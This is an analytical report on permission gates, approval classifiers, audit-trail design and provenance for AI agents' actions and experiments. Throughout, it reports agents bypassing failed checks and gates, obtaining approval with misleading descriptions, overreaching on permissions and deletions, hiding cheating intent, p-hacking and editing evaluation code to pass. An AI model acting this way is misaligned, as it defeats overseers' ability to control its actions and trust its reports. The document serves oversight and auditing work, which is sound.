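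An independent evaluation found that consent is a weak spot. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave agents 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the instructions left open which systems the agent could touch or how far it could go. Auto mode missed roughly four in five of the actions that went too far. Some of those were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier by design, but the classifier also missed about seven in ten of the overreaching actions it did examine. It wrongly blocked nearly a third of the acceptable ones.

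Ji and colleagues consider their result compatible with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested the system in the spring, before Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate depends heavily on the workload. A laboratory whose engineers give agents vague instructions on shared infrastructure should expect a miss rate above 17%, and could reduce it by giving clearer instructions.

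Two outside firms have since tested the classifier for Anthropic. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo held back some of the attacks for the retest, so the improvement probably didn't come only from patching known examples.

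Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well automated approval works.

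### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

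The comparison covers only flagged sessions, which are a small minority of all sessions and not a random sample, so it doesn't show that manual approval goes badly one time in sixteen. If the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the automated percentage falls without the classifier preventing anything. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer between interruptions, which gives them more chances to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result but isn't sufficient evidence on its own.

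Anthropic describes three incidents that the classifier prevented inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, Claude attempted to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
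- An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

All three are believable, and the second closely resembles the deletion example, where the expected-cost rule favours asking first. But they show only what the classifier can catch, not how often it does, because the company picked them from its successes and gave no matching list of what got through.

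The published error rates also may not apply to every monitor inside the laboratory. The monitor on Anthropic's main internal platform blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, whereas a checker that wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions would have blocked at least one in 250. So this monitor is either much more precise or much more permissive than the classifier in the March tests. If it is more permissive, it probably misses more of the actions it should block.

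### Fewer and larger decisions

An independent experiment with non-developers suggests that asking people for approval less often may not be enough on its own to counter approval fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, an automated filter allowed routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9%.

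The filter made no mistakes about overreach and nearly halved the number of prompts, but people approved 46% of the overreaching actions it showed them. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For example, most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm. An 18-action day is also too short to tire anyone. Even so, when a filter refers every doubtful action to a person, many of the overreaching actions it detects can still be approved. Claude Code avoids this by letting the classifier's block stand.

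Yan also let a third group set rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked less overreach than either other group. People seem reluctant to decide beforehand, so a laboratory probably has to write the firm rules itself.

Approval systems should improve the decisions people face as well as reduce their number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common type of approval prompt in deployed products, a raw command on a single line, also gives the user the least information. Approving a plan gives the user more to judge and replaces many separate prompts.

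*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working approval policy for scientific computing that lets agents read logs and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. Agents always need confirmation to submit a workflow to the computing system, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The scientist therefore makes one decision, just before the agent commits computing time. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent actions would include launching a large training run, deleting other people's jobs and widening an agent's permissions.

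Developers want something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The second preference corresponds closely to the classifier's main weakness.

Larger decisions can become routine too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on the code fell by 22% from reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, and Yu and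 colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out. A laboratory could test its own approvers' alertness as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally planting a request that looks dangerous but would have no effect if approved.

Removing the small approvals also removes the casual supervision that came with them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer who answered prompts all afternoon had some idea of what the agent was doing. If she no longer does, she needs a record to find out, and many developers don't have one. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit agent actions.

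Records of past approvals would help a laboratory decide which actions should need approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping, for each type of action, a history of what reviewers approved, what they changed and how it turned out, including proposals that never ran. If reviewers approve more and more restarts without changes and few cause trouble, the laboratory can reasonably stop requiring approval for restarts. If approvals and reversals both rise, reviewers are probably approving actions without checking them.

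Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's changes to production infrastructure, where mistakes can cost the most, and it said in March that the classifier is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes systems. The expected-cost rule supports this advice, even if reviewers are as inattentive as the testers. In the earlier example, an agent is about to delete running training jobs, and one such deletion in a hundred is a mistake that destroys $200,000 of work. With the classifier already in place, a routine click that catches 6 more of every 1,053 dangerous commands is worth about $11 per deletion and costs 50 cents. If an engineer checks whose jobs they are and catches half of what the classifier misses, her review is worth about $110 per deletion. She can spend several minutes on each one and still save the laboratory money, as long as it doesn't also ask her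 to approve every file edit.

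## What the record of an agent's action must contain

An agent deletes a training job on a shared cluster. The laboratory requires a job's owner to approve its deletion beforehand. A week later, somebody asks what happened to the model, and a reviewer has to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke the rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is genuine.

Nian and colleagues build their five dimensions of auditability from these questions, with two metrics for each.

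| Reviewer's question | Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each of them |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the session's phases that the record covers; amount of activity in the phases it misses |
| Did it break a rule? | Policy checkability | Share of rules that a reviewer can decide from the record; delay between a violation and its detection |
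| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Is the evidence genuine? | Evidence integrity | Strength of the protection against alteration; time needed to verify it |

One metric per dimension would hide too much. A log that lists every tool call but omits their arguments scores 100% for action coverage and close to zero for the share of fields retained. A record that covers 90% of a session's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

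Nian and colleagues call a session auditable if it passes a threshold on most of these metrics, but they have no evidence on where to set the thresholds, so a laboratory can use the framework to decide what to measure but not yet what score to require.

### A sample record

In this invented example, an engineer named Maya needs computing capacity, and her agent deletes a job that belongs to Tom. Here is the record of the deletion.

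| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 September 2026, 14:32:07 |
| Session | 4471, started by Maya |
| Model version | Build of 20 August 2026 |
| Instruction | "Free up 64 GPUs for tonight's evaluation" |
| Command | `delete-job --id 8812 --force` |
| Target | Training job 8812 |
| Owner | Tom |
| Approver | Tom |
| Approval time | 14:31:40 |
| Result | Job deleted, 64 GPUs released |

The owner and the approver are the same person, and he approved the command 27 seconds before it ran, so the deletion complied with the rule. A program could make these comparisons without understanding anything about training jobs. Nian and colleagues call rules of this kind structural, and their formal results cover only these rules. "Agents must not delete valuable work" isn't structural, because someone has to judge what the work was worth.

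The other fields help with questions that the rule doesn't cover. Maya asked for capacity and never mentioned job 8812, so the agent chose the target. The "force" argument may mean that the job couldn't save its progress, which affects how much Tom lost. If the laboratory later finds that the August build deletes things too readily, it can use the version field to search for other sessions that used the same build.

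### What one missing field does

Without the owner field, the reviewer can still see that Tom approved the deletion, but not whether he was entitled to. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the record whether the deletion complied with the rule or broke it. Nian and colleagues call this third outcome undecidable.

They state the general point as a proposition. Every structural rule requires a certain set of fields. If one of those fields is missing from all the entries that could bear on the rule, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied. The proof takes two steps:

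1. A rule is decidable only if the fields in all the relevant entries, pooled together, include every field the rule requires.
2. A field that is missing from each entry is also missing from the pool, so the rule is undecidable.

Logging more actions doesn't help if the entries omit each job's owner. If agents delete 10,000 jobs, 10,000 such entries still don't show who owned any of them. Without owners, the laboratory also can't check any other rule about ownership, such as who may lower a job's priority or open its saved models. If it has 20 structural rules and four depend on ownership, the share it can check falls from 100% to 80%, even though the log lists every action.

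Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result, and it does follow almost directly from the definition of "decidable". Its value is practical. Before anything goes wrong, a laboratory should list the fields that each of its rules needs and design the log to hold them.

The proposition is slightly too strong in practice. If the approver field is reliable and reads "none", the deletion broke the rule regardless of who owned the job. The missing owner therefore matters most when somebody did approve the deletion, because it then looks proper.

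A reviewer may also be able to find the job's owner elsewhere, such as in the cluster's register of jobs, which then counts as part of the record. But the register may drop a job once someone deletes it, or show only the current owner if the original owner has since handed the job to a colleague. Copying the owner's name into the entry at the time of the deletion avoids both problems.

### Blocked attempts, retries and approvals

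The sample record could be accurate and still mislead the reviewer. Consider what might have happened in the minutes before it:

- 14:20: The agent tries to delete job 8812, and the approval gate blocks it.
- 14:22: The agent tries to reduce the job to zero machines, which would have the same effect. The gate blocks that too.
- 14:25: The agent asks Tom whether it may "clean up a stalled job".
- 14:31: Tom approves.
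- 14:32: The agent deletes the job.

If the agent had asked Tom at the start, the final entry would be identical, and the deletion would still satisfy the owner rule. But the laboratory would want to know that the agent here tried to get around a block and then obtained approval with a description that may have been false.

Nian and colleagues give a similar example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the run was clean or the agent tried to evade the policy. In a real case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. If the log had included only successful commands, an auditor would have seen one ordinary release.

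Blocked attempts are also some of the best evidence of what an agent would do without the gate, but a reviewer has to know why the gate blocked them. According to Anthropic, the verdict "unavailable" in the logs of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, means that the automated check couldn't run or finish, so Cowork denied the action. Without that verdict, a reviewer might mistake a network fault for a dangerous command.

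A related problem is that empty fields are ambiguous. A blank approver field may mean that nobody approved the action or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open measurement problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For approvals, an easy partial remedy is to write "none" when there was no approver.

The timing of entries also matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design for agent software that writes one entry before each action, another after it, and another if the action fails. If a command crashes the machine, the entry written beforehand should still show that the agent issued the command.

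Existing products can record much of this. Anthropic documents an optional trace for Claude Code that links each user request to the tool calls it led to, and separates the time a call spent waiting for permission from the time it spent running. Claude Code's log format also records whether each permission decision came from a configured rule, a script supplied by the organisation, or the user. A reviewer could therefore tell whether the user approved a call or a standing permission the user never saw allowed it.

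But tracing is off by default. Even when an administrator turns it on, it redacts the user's instructions, tool input details and file contents unless the administrator enables each of them. A redacted trace of the deletion would show that a command ran and how long it took, but not which job it deleted. Even with content recording enabled, the trace omits tool output from any call that ends in an error, although that output may help explain what the agent did next. These are settings for customers, and a laboratory can choose fuller ones for its own staff.

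### Tracing an action to a person

Responsibility usually runs along a chain. In the simplest version of the example, Maya instructed an agent, which deleted the job. If Maya's agent passed the task to a second agent, the chain has three links. A log that records only the second agent captures one of them, so the action counts as unattributed under Nian and colleagues' main metric, which accepts only complete chains. Their own monitoring software, built partly to produce audit evidence, records the immediate agent and the session but not the full chain above them.

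Shared accounts make it hard to trace an agent's action to a person. Programs often run under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If thirty engineers' agents use one such account, an entry that names only the account doesn't show which engineer's agent acted. Anthropic warns of this problem with Claude Tag, which lets people assign work to Claude in Slack. In shared channels, Claude works under the organisation's identity, so the user fields in the log don't reliably show who made the request.

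Claude Tag lands 65% of the product engineering pull requests for Anthropic's Claude Code team, according to notes by Willison. The Slack conversation presumably shows who asked for each one, and the log includes a session identifier that leads to the transcript. So the evidence probably exists, but a reviewer has to join the two records to use it.

When an agent works under an employee's own login, the log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. For example, the cluster records that Maya deleted job 8812 whether she typed the command herself or an agent deleted the job without her knowledge. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends access tokens (digital passes that software presents to other software) that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it.

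In one incident at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Until someone cancelled the token, any program that could read it might have acted on GitHub in that engineer's name.

Delegation between agents also makes the instruction field harder to interpret. If Maya tells her agent to "free up 64 GPUs", and it tells a second agent to "delete job 8812", a reviewer who sees only the second agent's log may conclude that a person chose which job to delete. The record needs both the immediate instruction and the human request that started the work. Claude Code's traces help by placing a second agent's actions under the tool call that launched that agent.

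Sometimes there is no single chain to recover. One agent might label idle jobs as safe to delete, and another might routinely delete everything with that label, without either instructing the other. Nian and colleagues say that a reviewer then needs a map of which component influenced which, and this is much harder to record.

Git stores an author's name with each change but takes it from the user's settings, so a change under an engineer's name may be the engineer's work, their agent's, or a mixture. Assigning each line to a person or a machine becomes rather pointless once they have rewritten each other's code several times. For accountability, it is more useful to record the session that produced the change, who requested it, and who reviewed and merged it. According to Willison's notes, the Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review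 for less central parts of the product. The record should therefore show whether the reviewer was a person or a program.

If these fields are lost, the text may still help identify the agent. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Accuracy this low might give an investigator a lead, but it is not reliable enough to assign blame. A short deletion command probably contains too little text to carry the signal.

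### Delegation tokens and agent identifiers

It is better to establish the chain before the agent acts. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending the login systems that companies already use. Applied to the example, their scheme works as follows:

1. Maya signs in to an identity provider, the service that vouches for her to other systems.
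2. She registers her agent there, and it receives an identity of its own.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both identities, states what the agent may do and sets an expiry time.
4. The cluster verifies the token before it accepts a command.

Maya's token might allow the agent to delete only her own jobs. The cluster would then refuse the command against job 8812, and its log would show who had delegated what to which agent.

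South and colleagues recommend writing the limits as machine-readable permissions on particular resources, because software can enforce these even if someone has tricked the agent. An AI model can translate a plain-English instruction into such permissions, but the user must check the result, and errors are easy to miss in a long policy. When one agent passes work to another, the receiving agent restates its permissions in structured form. The first agent or the user approves the restatement, and the log records it.

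The scheme may require users to sign in repeatedly, and it lets the identity provider see everything their agents do. This loss of privacy is probably less serious inside a laboratory, which already runs its employees' login system, than on the open internet.

A delegation token also proves only that the agent had permission to act, not that it acted sensibly. If Maya's agent deletes one of her own jobs by mistake, the token is still valid and doesn't explain the mistake. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise the scheme for covering the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the session.

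Permissions can also go out of date. Tom might hand job 8812 to a colleague at noon and approve its deletion at 14:31 out of habit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority each time it acts, against the same versioned company record that governs human delegates, and then issuing a credential that works only once. Because the record has versions, a reviewer should be able to find out who had authority over the job at 14:31, not just who has it now.

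A token that names "Maya's agent" may not show which agent acted if Maya is running ten. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one conversation between one user and a model. User accounts distinguish Maya from Tom, but not Maya's ten sessions from one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that internet addresses may not reliably identify an instance either.

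In Chan and colleagues' design, an identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance. The information attached to an instance's identifier can include links to the instances that created it and the instances it created. A reopened session keeps its identifier. If a user branches a session, each branch gets a new identifier with a link to the original. An investigator who starts from the agent that deleted job 8812 could follow these links up to Maya's session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. In a laboratory that runs its own models, the developer and the deployer are the same company, so the link to the user is the useful one.

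A user can break these links by pasting the contents of one session into a new one. An agent could do much the same by leaving instructions in a file that another agent later reads. An attacker might also attach somebody else's identifier to its own agent. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against using identifiers as the only evidence in an investigation.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early in November of that year to judge whether such schemes would work at scale. The task is easier inside a laboratory than across the internet, because the laboratory controls the agents, the cluster and the login system, and so can refuse any command that arrives without a valid identity.

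### When the approver didn't understand, or nobody approved

The sample record shows that Tom approved the deletion, but not that he understood it. If the request showed only the command and arrived among forty others, he may not have recognised the number of his own job, but the agent still complied with the rule.

Whether Tom should answer for the loss depends on what he could have understood with reasonable care. If the request included the job's name and a warning that he would lose three days of unsaved work, he should. If it included only a number, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the request. A laboratory can't claim it didn't know of this risk, because Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed how readily people approve dangerous commands mixed in with many routine ones.

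The record should include the exact text of the request that the approver saw and how long they took to respond. An approval after one second suggests that they didn't read the request, though they may have been expecting it. The text also shows what the approval covered. If the record contains only "approved", a human reviewer could wrongly apply the approval to a similar action later in the session, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did.

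Where a classifier makes the decision, there is no human approver, and the approver field contains the name of a program. The law only partly settles who is then responsible. South and colleagues discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. South and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how the legal rules on agents and their principals will apply to autonomous software. A ruling that the company is liable to its customers also doesn't settle who is responsible within the company.

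When an agent causes damage, companies may be tempted to blame the nearest employee. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* mentions a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after one of the company's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment. Amazon blamed human error. That may have been fair, but an outsider can't check this without knowing who gave the tool its access and who decided it could delete the environment without further approval.

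A laboratory could divide responsibility in advance. Maya would be responsible for her instruction and the permissions she gave the agent. If a standing rule let agents delete other people's jobs, the person who maintains that rule would be responsible for it. The team that runs the classifier would be responsible for how often it fails. For each automatic approval, the log should then record which version of which rule or classifier allowed the action, so a reviewer can find out who is responsible.

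All three may blame one another, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. The simplest remedy is to make one manager answerable for the whole arrangement, including any loss that none of the others is clearly responsible for.

### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a laboratory can store this text with the command. Yu argues that an audit trail should include it, because people need to know why an agent acted as well as what it did. The short code example for his design stores the time, session, function name and any error, but not the reasoning, perhaps because actions are much easier to log.

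The main argument for keeping the agent's reasoning is that the same command can have very different causes. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be too eager to help, misunderstand what it is touching, follow instructions someone planted in a file it read, or pursue a goal of its own. If the agent had deleted job 8812 without asking, the sample record would look much the same in all four cases.

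The remedy, though, depends on the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning reads "job 8812 belongs to Maya", the laboratory may need to label its jobs more clearly. If it reads "Tom's job is idle and he won't mind", the agent needs better training or tighter permissions. Reasoning can also reveal a harmful plan when each action looks harmless on its own.

But an agent's reasoning can also sway whoever reads it. In Anthropic's tests, a version of its approval classifier that could read the agent's messages and tool results performed worse on cases of overreach than the version that received neither. Anthropic suspects that the longer text was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. This result does not show that the reasoning is usually false.

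*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) provides more direct evidence that reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions along with a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

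Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on a task, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. A laboratory that wants to use reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid training its models to make that reasoning look good.

In March 2026, Anthropic held that checks on actions and monitoring of reasoning complement each other. A rule may block what a model attempts even if the model conceals its intentions, and monitoring its reasoning may reveal intentions when its actions look harmless. On this view, reasoning can justify suspicion of an agent but shouldn't be enough to clear it. That seems right, because training is more likely to push a model towards acceptable-looking explanations than towards incriminating ones. When OpenAI's model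 openly described how it had got around a security scanner, the description deserved more weight than an excuse would have.

A reviewer should treat the agent's reasoning as a set of claims and check those that can be checked. If the agent wrote that job 8812 belonged to Maya and had been idle for six days, the reviewer can check both claims against the owner field and the job's log. The reviewer also needs the tool results that the agent had read. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive these, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up, but a later reviewer can if the record includes the search results. If the results named Maya as the owner, the agent's mistake was understandable, but if they named Tom, the reviewer should give little weight to its claim that the job was Maya's.

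An explanation the agent gives a week later is even weaker evidence. The model generates it anew from whatever part of the session it still has access to, and may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the deletion.

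## Records of experiments, training runs and evaluations

A log of an agent's commands may show that it trained 20 models and then wrote a report, but not which of the 20 produced the score in the report. When an agent deletes a job, a reviewer mainly wants to know what the agent did and who gave it permission. But a research result can be wrong even if the agent had permission for every step. To check a result, a reviewer has to connect it to the versions of the data and code, the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes a run's random choices), the runs the agent discarded, and the decisions behind all of these.

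### Which run produced the number

Agents often match the numbers they report to the wrong records. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's check for research integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

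The obvious automated check is to search the agent's files for the reported number, but this accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers. One paper reported a score of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a failed match isn't evidence of misconduct. A laboratory can avoid much of this work by having its software attach a run identifier to every number when it generates the report.

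Human teams have similar trouble. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of instructions for AI agents, reports that its team recovered 27 missing session records from cloud storage, but eight didn't match the results the team had kept. The team stored those eight separately instead of merging them, so it has full records for 412 of its 420 runs. It did not retain the sampling settings that the models actually used.

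### Recording decisions beside technical data

Ojewale and colleagues set out what their audit trail should record at each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Technical record | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, licence and collection method of each part; filtering steps; resulting dataset version | Approval of a source, or an exception for it |
| Training | Model version; settings sufficient to repeat the run | Approval to start a large run |
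| Adaptation | Fine-tuning data, human feedback and the models trained on it; or prompts and tools, if the weights stay fixed | Approval to use the data |
| Evaluation | Results, with the scripts and benchmark versions that produced them | Statement that the evaluation is complete |
| Release | Version in use, where it runs, its prompts and safeguards | Who authorised it, for what use and on what conditions |
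| Monitoring | Repeated checks, changes in behaviour, incidents | Who examined an incident, on what evidence, and what they decided |

If a laboratory starts from somebody else's model, the trail also records why it chose that model and what restrictions came with it.

The central proposal is to log decisions as events in the same sequence as the technical data. These decisions include approvals, risk waivers (which allow a departure from the normal controls) and attestations (statements that somebody vouches for). Each event records the person responsible, their reason, and the datasets or models it covers.

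Suppose a team wants to use a dataset before the lawyers have finished checking its licence. A manager grants a waiver for small experiments until the end of June, but in July somebody uses the dataset in a large training run. An ordinary experiment tracker would store the right dataset version and settings for that run, but wouldn't show that it violated the waiver. If the waiver is in the same record under the same dataset identifier, a program can detect the violation.

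Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library to demonstrate the idea. An engineer adds it to a training script with a few lines of code, and it logs the settings (including the seed), each evaluation and each saved version of the model. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool that asks for an owner and a reason. Everything goes into one file, which a verifier can check for later changes.

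The library shows that the parts can be combined. Its creators say it adds only modest overhead, but they report no measurements and no trial with engineers or auditors. They also acknowledge that the trail establishes the order of events but not which events caused others.

Research agents also complicate record-keeping because they make many small decisions, such as dropping a run or switching to another metric, that nobody would enter as an approval or a waiver. An agent that writes the training script decides whether to attach the logger, too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds this to be a general weakness: tools for recording experiments exist, but agents decide whether to use them. It would be safer for the cluster to log every job it starts, whatever the script contains.

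*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which agent-written code can enter an analysis only as a committed tool, one saved as a version in the project's repository, and every output carries its provenance. The agents are also told in their instructions that they won't be penalised for declaring a failure, which gives them less reason to hide one.

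### Checking a claimed improvement

Suppose Maya asks an agent to improve the recipe for training a small model. The standard recipe scores 62.0% on a test, and the agent reports that a new learning-rate schedule scores 63.0%. Before she adopts the change, she should rule out several other explanations for the higher score.

| Possible explanation | Records needed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong run | Identifier of the run behind each score | Open that run's result file |
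| Selected run | Every run of both recipes, including failed and discarded ones, with seeds | Compare averages over all runs |
| Changed test | Versions of the test data and scoring code for both scores | Score both models on one version |
| Scoring error | The model's raw answers and the grader's decisions | Regrade a sample by hand |
| Another difference | Full settings, code changes and training time | Rerun with only the schedule changed |

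Choosing the best of 20 seeds can produce the whole gain even if the new schedule does nothing. If scores are normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 62.9%. The average of all 20 runs is far more informative because its standard error is only 0.5/√20, or about 0.11 points. If that average is 63.0%, and the 62.0% also comes from many runs, the gain is almost certainly not luck. But Maya can calculate the average only if she has the 19 runs that the agent didn't report.

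Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen. Agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

Reading a report carefully does little to reveal how an agent chose its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given the same data and question but different personas often reached opposite conclusions. Yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the problem was how the agent had chosen it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could detect after-the-fact selection. Its accuracy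 was 53.5%, little better than chance, when it read only the paper, and 70% when it also had the logs and code, which still left it wrong in three cases out of ten.

The record should also include Maya's messages, because the pressure to select results may come from her. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes users who asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking (trying different analyses until one looks significant) itself. The team now audits completed sessions for such requests and recommendations.

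A laboratory also can't rely on agents to avoid p-hacking. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), frontier agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper proposes replaying the agent to detect selection and correct the statistics for it. To do this, the laboratory would presumably need to have kept the original data, the instructions and access to the same model version. A single rerun wouldn't be enough, because an agent may act differently each time.

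Good records can also clear an agent of suspected misconduct. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and all the code that agents had committed while producing two papers. Seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the review found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. This finding depended on the records, though two papers are too few to establish how often agents misreport experiments.

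A changed test can be harder to notice than a selected run. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to reach a fixed level of accuracy in fewer training steps, much as in the contest that OpenAI's long-running model entered. The baseline passes at 3,250 steps under the contest's check and at 3,290 under the company's stricter one. An agent could claim a 40-step improvement without changing the training method by measuring the baseline with the company's check and its own entry with the contest's.

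Agents may also exploit the test deliberately. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the code changes, commit histories and experiment journals behind 252 agent solutions. Manual review confirmed only three as novel, and agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to have exploited a loophole in the evaluation. An unusually original method is therefore a reason to inspect the scoring code first.

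An unchecked claim can spread into later work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analysed logs from an earlier training-speed contest and found that, of the experiments an agent read as improvements, only 16% had beaten the run's best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91%. These figures come from only eight runs, but they are a good reason to record which experiment each new one started from. If Maya's 63.0% turns out to be luck, she will need to find everything the agent built on it.

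Recording some choices before the first run also helps. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can adjust to suit their results, including the model version, the prompts, the number of samples and the metric. If Maya and the agent log in advance that they will compare average scores over 20 seeds, she can recognise a later switch to the best seed as a departure from the plan. They can still explore freely, as long as they then test anything promising on fresh seeds.

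### Why evaluation scores need logs

The same questions arise when a laboratory tests an agent's own abilities. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail result isn't enough to support the conclusions people draw from it. The score may misstate what the agent can do, may not carry over to real use, or may not show dangerous actions the agent took during the task.

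Evaluation scores can be too high or too low. Some agents have found a later version of a project's code in its history and copied the fix they were supposed to write, and others have edited the evaluation code so that it reported success. A scoring bug in one benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

The paper's main case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated customers' requests under an airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the share of tasks that a model could pass five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

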